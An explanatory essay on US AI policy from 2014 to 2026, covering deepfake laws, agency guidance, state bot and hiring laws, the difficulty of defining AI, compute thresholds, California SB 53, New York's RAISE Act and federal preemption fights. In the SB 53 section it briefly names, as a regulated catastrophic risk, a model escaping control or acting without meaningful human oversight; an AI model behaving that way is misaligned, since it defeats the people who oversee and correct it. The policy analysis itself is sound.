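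Congress first legislated on deepfakes in the defence act of December 2019, which ordered a report on their use by foreign powers, required the government to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at US elections, and set up a prize for detection technology, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* of December 2020 supported research on detecting deepfakes.

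A separate Deepfake Report Act passed the Senate in October 2019 and then went to a House subcommittee. Its sponsors tried again by proposing it as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law* (2020). The final defence act required the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes annually for five years and ordered a military study of fakes that showed service members and their families. None of these provisions restricted anyone who made a deepfake or sold the software. Their focus on foreign adversaries suggests that Congress was worried about national security, which was not a theme of Pichai's later remarks on deepfakes.

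### Federal agencies

Many kinds of medical software, including software that used AI, already needed FDA authorisation before sale. In April 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of a system that detected diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Software that keeps learning is harder to fit into this process, because it may no longer behave like the version the FDA reviewed.

The FDA, which Musk had named as a model for an AI regulator, already regulated medical AI. In April 2019 it published a discussion paper proposing that manufacturers describe in advance which changes they expected to make to a product and how they would test them. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could make those changes without a new review each time. The paper only asked for comments, and the FDA acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the idea in full. The proposal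 grew out of the agency's ordinary work on medical devices and would have made an existing duty more flexible.

The FTC published advice on algorithms in April 2020. Andrew Smith, its head of consumer protection, told companies to be open about their use of AI, explain their decisions, test for discrimination and keep their data accurate. The post was soft law, but in it Smith reminded companies of consumer and credit laws that the FTC could enforce.

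In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software that uses neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, except to Canada. The department issued this binding federal rule on national security grounds, under export powers it already had, and the rule had little to do with consumers. It covered one product and did not regulate AI development in general.

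### States and cities

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, came much closer to regulating ordinary companies. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not violate the law. The legislature acted after the discovery that automated accounts had spread political messages during the 2016 election. The law sets no penalty of its own, so officials have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

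Illinois's video interview law, passed in 2019, took effect on 1 January 2020. Employers who use AI to assess recorded interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain in general terms how the software works and get their consent. Applicants can also have their videos deleted. The law was a response to software employers were already using to score interviews. It originally had no stated penalty or right to sue, so it barely qualifies for the top row of the scale. A few weeks after it took effect, IBM asked governments for similar disclosure duties.

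Three states passed early deepfake laws in 2019. Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to fake ones. Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California restricted deceptive videos of candidates before elections and let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. Offenders could be prosecuted or sued, but the laws mostly targeted the people who made or spread the fakes, not the developers of the software.

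In 2017 the New York City council member James Vacca proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He was partly inspired by ProPublica's investigation of racial bias in software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The version that became law in January 2018 instead created a task force to recommend procedures. Its members complained that the city would not give them a full list of the automated systems it used, and their November 2019 report contained mostly general recommendations. Several other cities restricted their own use of facial recognition during this period, after campaigns about policing and privacy.

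The government measure most clearly linked to Musk is a 2018 California resolution, without legal force, that supported the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 weapons letter, published these 23 statements on AI research, ethics and long-term risk in 2017. Musk and Hassabis were among those who endorsed them.

### International principles

In May 2019, 42 countries adopted AI principles developed through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body made up mainly of rich democracies. The countries agreed that AI should respect human rights and be transparent, secure and accountable. The principles do not bind any government or company, but they gave countries some common language for later laws. Industry representatives, officials, academics and others sat on the expert group that helped prepare them. Joining the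 group gave companies a more direct form of influence than making speeches, but it is hard to tell what they contributed.

In November 2019 the members of the UN weapons treaty that Musk and other founders had written to in 2017 endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The members affirmed that the laws of war apply to such weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they did not ban anything. They had first met on the subject in May 2014, after a campaign by human rights groups and more than a year before the first industry letter. The letters therefore did not put the subject on the agenda, though they may have helped to keep it there.

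### The record, graded

The table lists the measures in order of legal force, with the two failed bills last.

| Measure | Result | Grade | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule for image-analysis software, 2020 | In force | Duties on private companies | National security |
| California bot law, 2018 | In force | Duties on private companies | Bots in the 2016 election |
| Illinois video interview law, 2019 | In force | Duties on private companies, without a stated penalty | Hiring software already in use |
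| State deepfake laws, 2019 | In force | Duties on private companies and individuals | Fake pornography and election videos |
| AI in Government Act, 2020 | Enacted | Duties on government users | Efficiency of government |
| National AI Initiative Act | Enacted 1 January 2021 | Funding or study | International competition; its committee resembles Musk's |
| Federal deepfake provisions, 2019–21 | Enacted | Funding or study | Foreign disinformation |
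| New York City task force, 2018 | Reported in 2019 | Funding or study | News reports of bias |
| White House report, 2016 | Published | Guidance | Earlier work on big data |
| Executive order, 2019 | In force | Guidance | International competition |
| OMB memorandum, 2020 | Issued | Guidance | The executive order |
| FDA discussion paper, 2019 | Open questions remained | Guidance | Existing regulation of devices |
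| FTC advice, 2020 | Published | Guidance | Existing consumer law |
| California resolution, 2018 | Adopted | Guidance | Principles that Musk endorsed |
| OECD principles, 2019 | Adopted | Guidance | Governments, with industry experts |
| Weapons principles, 2019 | Endorsed | Guidance | Human rights campaign, with support from industry letters |
| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 | Died in committee | None (would have been a study) | Unclear; resembles Musk's request |
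| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 | Died in committee | None (would have been duties on private companies) | News reports and privacy law |

### Did AI bills do worse than other bills?

Most bills failed in these years too. The 2017–18 Congress produced 442 public laws from roughly 11,000 bills and joint resolutions (about 4%), and the 2019–20 Congress produced 344 from roughly 14,000 (about 2.4%). These rates understate how often proposals become law, because a House bill and its Senate companion count as two bills and at most one of them can be enacted.

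If the 2019–20 Congress had considered 30 separate bills placing AI duties on companies, each with the usual 2.4% chance of becoming law, the chance that all 30 would fail would have been about 48% (0.976^30). Congress would have had to consider more than 120 such bills before that chance fell below 5%. This is only a rough guide, because real bills are not independent and some never have a serious chance. Still, the failure of a few bills like the Algorithmic Accountability Act needs no explanation specific to AI.

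AI arguably did rather well as a subject of federal legislation. Of the six federal proposals above that had their own titles, Congress enacted the substance of four: the AI in Government Act, the National AI Initiative Act, the Deepfake Report Act and the research act on deepfakes. The six are not a fair sample, because laws attract more attention than failed bills. The result also depends on how enactments are counted, because three of the four became law inside larger packages.

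All the successful proposals also gave agencies money, reports to write or plans to publish, and placed no requirements on private companies. Such bills gave opponents little to object to, and members of both parties could support them as a way to compete with China. Congress passed AI measures several times and chose the weaker ones each time, so the general difficulty of passing a law does not explain this pattern. Congress did not pass one very mild bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, but it enacted much of the same idea three years later.

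Some of the calls also had little time to produce law by the end of 2020. Pichai and Rometty made theirs that January, weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic took over most governments' agendas. In the European Union, a successful proposal took well over a year on average to become law. Musk's and Altman's calls had much more time, so they are better evidence that such calls produced little law.

### The law that already applied

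Counting only new AI laws understates how much law governed AI. A company that breaks a general law is usually still liable if it used software to do it. An employer who rejects women because of their sex violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 whether a manager or an algorithm makes the decision. The law firm Jones Day warned employers in 2019 that they already faced Title VII claims over biased AI, and that age and disability discrimination laws applied too.

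Title VII can apply to hiring software even if nobody intended to discriminate, and applying it doesn't require a legal definition of AI. Suppose the software passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a rate below four-fifths as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The employer would then have to show that the screening was job-related and necessary for the business. If it succeeded, the applicants could still win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt an equally useful method with a less discriminatory effect.

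Other laws worked similarly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to notify people denied credit or a job because of information in a consumer report. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker. Existing law could be stricter than a new AI law might have been. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the 2016 rule on small commercial drones required a licensed operator who kept the aircraft in sight, and that aviation regulators had not yet announced a clear path to allowing fully autonomous flight.

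Existing law is a good answer to some of the industry calls. Pichai had asked governments to build on it, and much of it was in force before he wrote. It also supports OMB's view that many AI applications raise no new legal issues.

But most of these laws work only after someone has been harmed, and the victim has to discover the harm. A job applicant rejected by software may never learn that it was used, let alone how it treated other applicants. To show a pattern, she would need data from the employer, which may have bought the software from a company that won't explain it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made large companies look for bias before anyone sued. The Illinois law addressed a smaller part of the problem by requiring employers to tell applicants about the software. OMB also conceded that it could be unclear who was legally responsible for a decision made by AI under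 existing law.

Existing law did much less to address Musk's and Altman's concerns. Laws protecting customers from deception and job applicants from unfair rejection did not cover the risks of a powerful system that a lab trained and kept for internal use. No general federal rule required the lab to tell the government what the system could do or to test it for catastrophic risks. A lawsuit would be of little use after a disaster on the scale Musk feared. The closest the government came to the monitoring Altman had proposed was a 2016 recommendation that companies voluntarily share news of their progress.

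## No agreed thing to regulate

To cover powerful systems that labs kept for internal use, Congress would have needed to put a new duty on AI developers, and that duty would have had to apply to something officials could identify. Inspectors can easily identify an elevator, but officials enforcing a rule about "artificial intelligence" would first have to decide what counts as AI, and every company that writes software would have to guess their answer.

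The definition often also determines how far an agency's authority extends. Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Governing AI* that partial or missing definitions create uncertainty and invite costly lawsuits over whether a measure applies.

### Why "AI" was a poor target

The difficulty of defining AI starts with the word "intelligence". Definitions tend to compare machines with people because people are the only beings that everyone agrees are intelligent, as Scherer (2016) explains in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Scherer, a lawyer, put the 2015 version of the article online about three months after Altman's post. He points out that the standard for intelligence keeps changing. Playing chess used to be a mark of intelligence, but after a computer beat the world's best player in 1997, people decided that chess was not such good evidence. John McCarthy, who coined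 the term AI, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". If a court went by ordinary usage, a law on AI would cover less as the technology succeeded.

Scherer also considered defining AI as machines that pursue goals, but a machine that stamps metal arguably has a goal. Defining it as machines that act rationally would cover video-game opponents, which don't need regulating, and could miss a program that is dangerous because it acts irrationally. For his article, he settled on machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them, and admitted that this was circular.

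A drafter can define AI by what the software does. The National AI Initiative Act covers machine-based systems that, for objectives people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The blog post *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* calls this definition quite broad and objects that people now apply the term even to linear regression, a way of fitting a line to data that dates from the 1800s. A shop's spreadsheet that predicts ice-cream sales from the weather forecast would arguably qualify. The broad definition did no harm in a law that mainly funded research, but in a licensing law it could have required the shopkeeper to apply for a licence.

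Researchers and policymakers also tended to mean different things by AI. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) surveyed AI researchers and examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and nonprofit groups. About two-thirds of the 86 researchers in one survey preferred definitions based on reasoning or acting correctly by some technical standard. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

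The documents are an imperfect guide to what legislators thought, because companies and campaigners wrote some of them. Still, a definition based on human likeness suits imagined future systems better than the software police already use. Earlier research that Krafft and colleagues cite found that city employees did not count automated licence-plate readers as AI. In another of their surveys, 80% of 98 researchers said the readers were AI. They also largely agreed that Siri was AI (93%) and that binoculars were not, and split only over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Experts could classify particular products fairly well without a shared definition, so a legislature could probably have regulated a list of products sooner than AI as a whole.

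Companies in almost every industry use AI, so a general rule would also have to work in very different settings. An accuracy standard that made sense for cancer scans would be far too strict for film recommendations.

Developers were also hard to find. A nuclear plant or chemical works needs an expensive site with workers on it, so regulators know where it is and who runs it. Scherer argued that someone could write AI code in a dorm room, using components that strangers in other countries had built for other purposes. He added that outsiders might not be able to see how the finished system worked. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Their profiles listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, or no location at all.

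Even so, Scherer thought effective regulation was possible, because large companies were already doing much of the important work. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years. He also suggested that an agency could bar developers from testing uncertified AI on systems above a set level of computing power. Legislators later adopted a similar idea, but Scherer mentioned it only as one possible testing rule.

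### Turning Altman's request into a statute

The most practical part of Altman's 2015 plan was his request that governments observe groups developing superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). A congressional lawyer might have drafted it like this:

> A person developing superhuman machine intelligence shall demonstrate the current capabilities of its systems to the Agency every six months. Beyond the checkpoint, that person shall develop such systems only on computers with no network connection. A person who violates this section is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

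The six-month interval and the fine are invented, because Altman specified neither.

A law on developing superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), read literally, might have covered nobody, because no SMI existed and a company could deny that its current work amounted to developing one. A law covering anyone who intended to build SMI might have included DeepMind, whose stated mission was to solve intelligence, but a company could avoid it by changing how it described its goals. Altman also wanted governments to look for groups "being aided by significant machine intelligence", but in 2015 that arguably described anyone who used Google.

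A regulatory "checkpoint" has to be something a developer can recognise when they reach it. Superhuman performance at one task would come far too early, since chess programs had reached it in the 1990s. Waiting for superhuman performance at nearly everything would defeat the purpose of the safeguards, which were supposed to prevent accidents before then. Anyone drafting the law could choose a test in between, but they would need to know which abilities appear shortly before the dangerous ones, and nobody did.

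An inspector would have little evidence to work with. Altman did not want to make companies disclose their methods, so an inspector watching a demonstration would not know whether it showed the company's best system. Visiting the building would not help much either, because computers training an AI look much the same as computers serving web pages.

The penalty is for missing a required demonstration, which is easy to prove once everyone agrees that the company had to give one. Whether it had to depends on what "superhuman machine intelligence" and "checkpoint" mean, and American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty if a law is too vague for people to know what it requires. Altman was counting on companies to avoid breaking major laws, but they can do that only if they can tell when a law applies.

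The lawyer could make the draft enforceable by covering every company that does machine-learning research and has more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but it would then apply mostly to the wrong companies. It would cover Google but not OpenAI, which started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Some banks and supermarkets would have to demonstrate their sales forecasts.

### Counting computation

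In 2023, governments began to use a different trigger, the compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A simple formula estimates this number well for most language models.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

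**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The threshold in later American laws is 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times as many.

An official can check for computation on that scale because it takes many chips, which someone has to buy or rent, power and house. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 chips a full year, and real training runs need more because chips rarely reach full speed.

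Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available first filter for general-purpose models. More compute tends to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and a cloud provider can help verify it without revealing the developer's methods. The cost of computation also keeps most small companies below the threshold. A developer therefore knows whether it is covered and an inspector has a figure to check, which solves most of the problems in the 2015 draft.

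Congress could hardly have used the same threshold earlier. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it would have taken about four years to grow from GPT-3's level to 10^26, so a law passed in 2020 with that threshold would probably have covered nobody until around 2024. A threshold set at the level of the largest models of 2015 would have been about 1,000 times too low by 2020. An earlier threshold would also have rested on much weaker evidence, because the best-known research on how performance improves with compute appeared only in 2020.

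President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government about models above the 10^26 threshold and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 for its duties on the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Who the new laws cover

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A developer comes under the law when it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold, so it can know its status before the model is finished.

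SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

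SB 53 also has a general definition of an AI model, which is about as broad as the federal one. This breadth does little harm because the compute threshold excludes simple tools such as the ice-cream spreadsheet.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act eventually reached almost the same definition. It originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend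 the general business law* (2026), copies California's main definitions almost word for word.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

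The table compares the hypothetical 2015 statute with the two state laws.

| | 2015 draft | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone developing SMI | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What triggers the duties | Work on SMI, then an undefined checkpoint | Starting a large enough training run, releasing a model or having a safety incident | The same |
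| Evidence for an inspector | A demonstration the company chooses | Published plans and reports, confidential risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblowers | Published plans and reports, confidential risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, a statement of who owns the company |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each missed demonstration | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

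In California, SB 53's civil penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded lab with no product to sell could train a frontier model and ignore its reporting duties without facing that penalty. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model falls outside both laws, because it has not trained a frontier model. The laws are less clear about a company that makes small changes to another developer's frontier model, since both count the original training run towards the compute total.

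The main federal proposals of 2026 concentrate on the same few developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would block some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would not directly cover most companies that only use AI (PYMNTS, *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill that would create a federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

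*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. By then, a workable definition of what to regulate had existed for nearly three years, so the lack of one can't explain why Congress still had not passed a law on frontier developers.

### Compute as a weak proxy for danger

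A model's training compute is a fairly weak indicator of how dangerous it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that even a model's abilities are an imperfect guide to its risk, and that compute is one step further removed from risk. A small model that specialises in designing viruses could be more dangerous than a huge one that mostly writes marketing copy.

The link between compute and ability also changes over time. Developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation, and they can improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore match one trained with 10^26 and still fall well below the legal threshold. They also discuss a 2024 paper by Hooker, who warns that compute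 thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, which is why they want compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would help determine which safeguards the developer needs. SB 53 largely follows this approach, using compute to determine who must disclose information and plan for risks. It does not ban any model for being too large. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

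### Legislating without a precise definition

Legislatures often pass vague laws and leave the details to an agency. In 1914 Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" and left the new Federal Trade Commission to decide what they were. Scherer proposed something similar for AI. An agency would define the term and review the definition periodically, and the legislature would have to approve each version because the definition would set the limits of the agency's power. He expected any definition to cover too much or too little, but noted that this problem was familiar in law.

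Congress could have acted on Musk's or Altman's request without defining AI, but it would have needed an agency to define it, and no agency was responsible for AI as a whole. Leaving the definition to an agency can also just postpone the argument, since companies could still have fought over it while the agency wrote its rules, and then in court.

Legislators could also have written precise laws about particular uses of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) argues that policymakers can often find a definition that suits a specific application. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* recommends that laws leave out the term "AI" and instead name the risks they are meant to reduce. Waller, in *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation*, would regulate harmful conduct, whatever technology people use. Illinois had little difficulty describing AI analysis of video interviews in law, and California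 was able to describe a bot that hides what it is.

The early state laws fit the prediction that narrow uses of AI would be regulated first. But many narrow uses still had no federal rule by the end of 2020, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act died in committee even though it dealt with a recognisable type of software. The difficulty of defining AI therefore explains well why Musk's and Altman's calls were so hard to turn into law, but it explains much less about IBM's call for rules on particular uses.

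### Whether waiting was right

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. According to Büthe and colleagues, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman argue similarly that specific risks of AI emerge only in the early years of development, yet governments have a narrow window to act before early choices become hard to reverse.

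Altman's safeguards make the case for waiting look quite strong. In 2015 he was impressed by programs that captioned photographs and played video games. The systems that caused most of the alarm after 2022 were language models that companies trained on internet text and sold online. Altman's requirement for isolated computers could have blocked ordinary chatbots, or officials might have granted so many exceptions that it achieved little.

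In an article on the forum of CompTIA, a technology trade association, one writer argued that regulators generally need not concern themselves with an invention until it leaves the laboratory. The writer said lawmakers did not have to respond when Einstein published E=mc², but did once people could use the energy from splitting atoms. This reasoning holds if harm begins when a product goes on sale. But Musk and Altman feared a system that could cause harm during development, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

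Congress had less reason to delay acting on Altman's request that companies periodically show the government what their systems could do, because a mistaken reporting rule mostly creates paperwork, while a mistaken design rule can stop useful research. Officials would also have learned something about the technology before they had to write stricter rules. Congress could have given the reporting requirement an expiry date, which would have addressed Musk's complaint that regulations are "immortal".

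## No committee or agency in charge

Even a temporary duty to report on AI development needs an agency to receive the reports. Between 2014 and 2020, no federal agency had authority over AI as a whole, and many congressional committees could claim jurisdiction over part of it.

### Who could regulate which AI

A May 2026 Future of Life Institute guide for congressional staff lists eight Senate committees and seven House committees with a role in AI. The Armed Services committees, for instance, deal with military AI, and the Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. Committee boundaries change slowly, so the list would have looked much the same in 2014.

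Authority over companies was less scattered than these numbers suggest. The Senate Commerce Committee oversaw the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, while a different committee oversaw the Food and Drug Administration. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee oversaw all of these agencies except the FAA. A determined chair of Senate Commerce or House Energy and Commerce could have advanced a fairly broad AI bill.

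Committee boundaries probably affected what Congress passed. The National AI Initiative Act grew out of a bill from the leaders of the House Science Committee, which can authorise research but has little power over private companies. The AI in Government Act went through the Senate committee that oversees how the government runs. The Algorithmic Accountability Act went to the two commerce committees, which could have put duties on companies. Unclear jurisdiction can't explain why that bill failed, because it had one obvious committee in each chamber and an agency, the FTC, to write the rules.

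Each of the four agencies could reach some uses of AI through laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

| Agency | What it could regulate | Main limits | Main AI-related action by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses | Not most nonprofits, and usually no fine for a first offence | Advice and individual cases |
| FDA | Software meant to diagnose or treat disease | Not wellness apps, hospital administration or some tools that advise doctors | Approval of individual products, and a discussion paper |
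| NHTSA | The safety of vehicles and their parts | No approval before sale, and states license drivers | Voluntary guidance on automated driving |
| FAA | Aircraft, including drones | Not software with no role in aviation | Binding rules for drones |

No federal agency was in charge of the development of general AI systems. Suppose that in 2018 a lab had trained a system that could write software and operate a computer, and had kept it for internal use. The system had no medical purpose and was not part of a car or an aircraft, so neither the FDA nor the transport safety regulators could have reviewed it. The lab had no customers for the FTC to protect. If the lab was a nonprofit, as OpenAI was until it added a for-profit arm in 2019, it was probably outside the FTC's jurisdiction anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could have published a standard for such systems,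 but it had no power to enforce one.

If the lab had later sold the system to hospitals for reading scans, the FDA could have reviewed that product. But it still would have had no authority over the training or the lab's other uses of the system, which were what worried Musk and Altman.

### Musk's three audiences

Musk has said he took his warning to President Obama, to Congress and to the governors. None of them could have enacted a general AI law alone. A president can't normally create new duties for companies, Congress usually needs the president's signature, and a governor needs a legislature.

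However, all three could have done more. Biden based the reporting duties in his 2023 executive order on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which was also available to Obama in 2015. Using it would have invited a legal challenge, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, but a president who took Musk's warning seriously could have tried.

States also had more power than the meeting in Providence suggested. In 2017, many of the leading labs had offices in California, and no federal law prevented the state's legislature from requiring them to report on their work. The legislature did so in 2025 with SB 53. The law didn't need a new AI agency, because the state's emergency services office receives the incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law.

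### The loss of Congress's technology office

Congress once had an office that could have helped it understand AI. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, wrote long reports on technical subjects for its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, evenly divided between the parties, oversaw it. In 1995 the new Republican majority cut off its funding of about $20 million a year as part of a drive to shrink government. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million to restart it, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

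OTA could have done the fact-finding that Musk kept asking for, and it would have belonged to Congress rather than to one agency or committee. Its closure is still a weak explanation for the missing laws, because OTA advised Congress and could not regulate anyone. Legislators could also have learned a good deal about AI from other sources by 2017 if more of them had wanted to. In November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate hearing on AI at which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman testified. GAO published its own assessment of AI in 2018.

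### Proposals for an AI agency

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution. He argued that agencies kept facing the same technical problems separately, without enough engineers to solve them. For example, when drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, NHTSA had to ask NASA to check whether the electronics were the cause.

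Calo's commission would at first have been mainly an adviser. It would have employed engineers, funded research and helped other agencies, courts and legislators with robots and the software that controls them. This would have dealt with the shortage of expertise but done almost nothing about the gap in authority, since the FDA, for example, would still have had no power over a general system.

Thierer objected even to this modest version, arguing that an agency for a particular technology would tend to restrict products before anyone had shown that they were harmful. Another objection is that robots have too little in common for one agency to oversee them all. Engineers judging a surgical robot, for example, need to know about surgery, and the FDA already employs people who do.

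Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed a much stronger agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article. The agency would classify algorithms by complexity and danger. It could require disclosures from companies or restrict how they used an algorithm. Companies would have to prove in trials that the riskiest kinds were safe and effective before selling them. Tutt thought the comparison with drugs was apt because doctors can establish that a drug works without fully understanding how, and the same may be true of a complicated algorithm.

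The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other respects. A company tests a drug for a particular disease, while a general AI system has many uses. If each update needed a new trial, the agency would either block most updates or approve them with little scrutiny. The agency Tutt proposed would also have controlled sales, not the development that worried Musk and Altman.

Scherer's plan relied more on lawsuits. The agency he proposed would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could still sell uncertified ones. If an uncertified system hurt someone, everyone responsible for it would be liable even if they had been careful, while a company with a certified system would be liable only if it had been negligent. Companies would therefore have a reason to seek certification, and the agency would not have to review every system. The threat of a lawsuit would do much less to deter a company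 from taking a risk so large that it could never pay for the damage.

Congress adopted none of these proposals. Each would have required substantial political effort when few voters were demanding that Congress regulate AI, and a committee chair who gave up part of an existing agency's work would have lost influence.

### The fight over state laws

States filled some of the gap, and by 2025 the main institutional dispute was whether Congress should stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would fit the Senate's budget rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

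The senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear that the ban would lose. But the proposal had an obvious weakness, because it would have suspended state laws without putting any federal duties in their place. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed later that year.

President Donald Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered burdensome, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some broadband funding. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after this one was issued. To block a state law, the administration needed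 a court to find that it was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law, and there was no general federal AI law for it to conflict with.

### The federal bills of 2026

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, offered federal duties in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws specifically about developing AI models. States could still have regulated how people used the models. According to Roll Call, Trahan's staff said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

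The draft would have given much of the technical work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group inside NIST. It would have raised CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. CAISI would still have had to work with the Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

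Most of the criticism was about preemption. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum protection in state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but thought preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Some Republicans also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who rejected preemption outright, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

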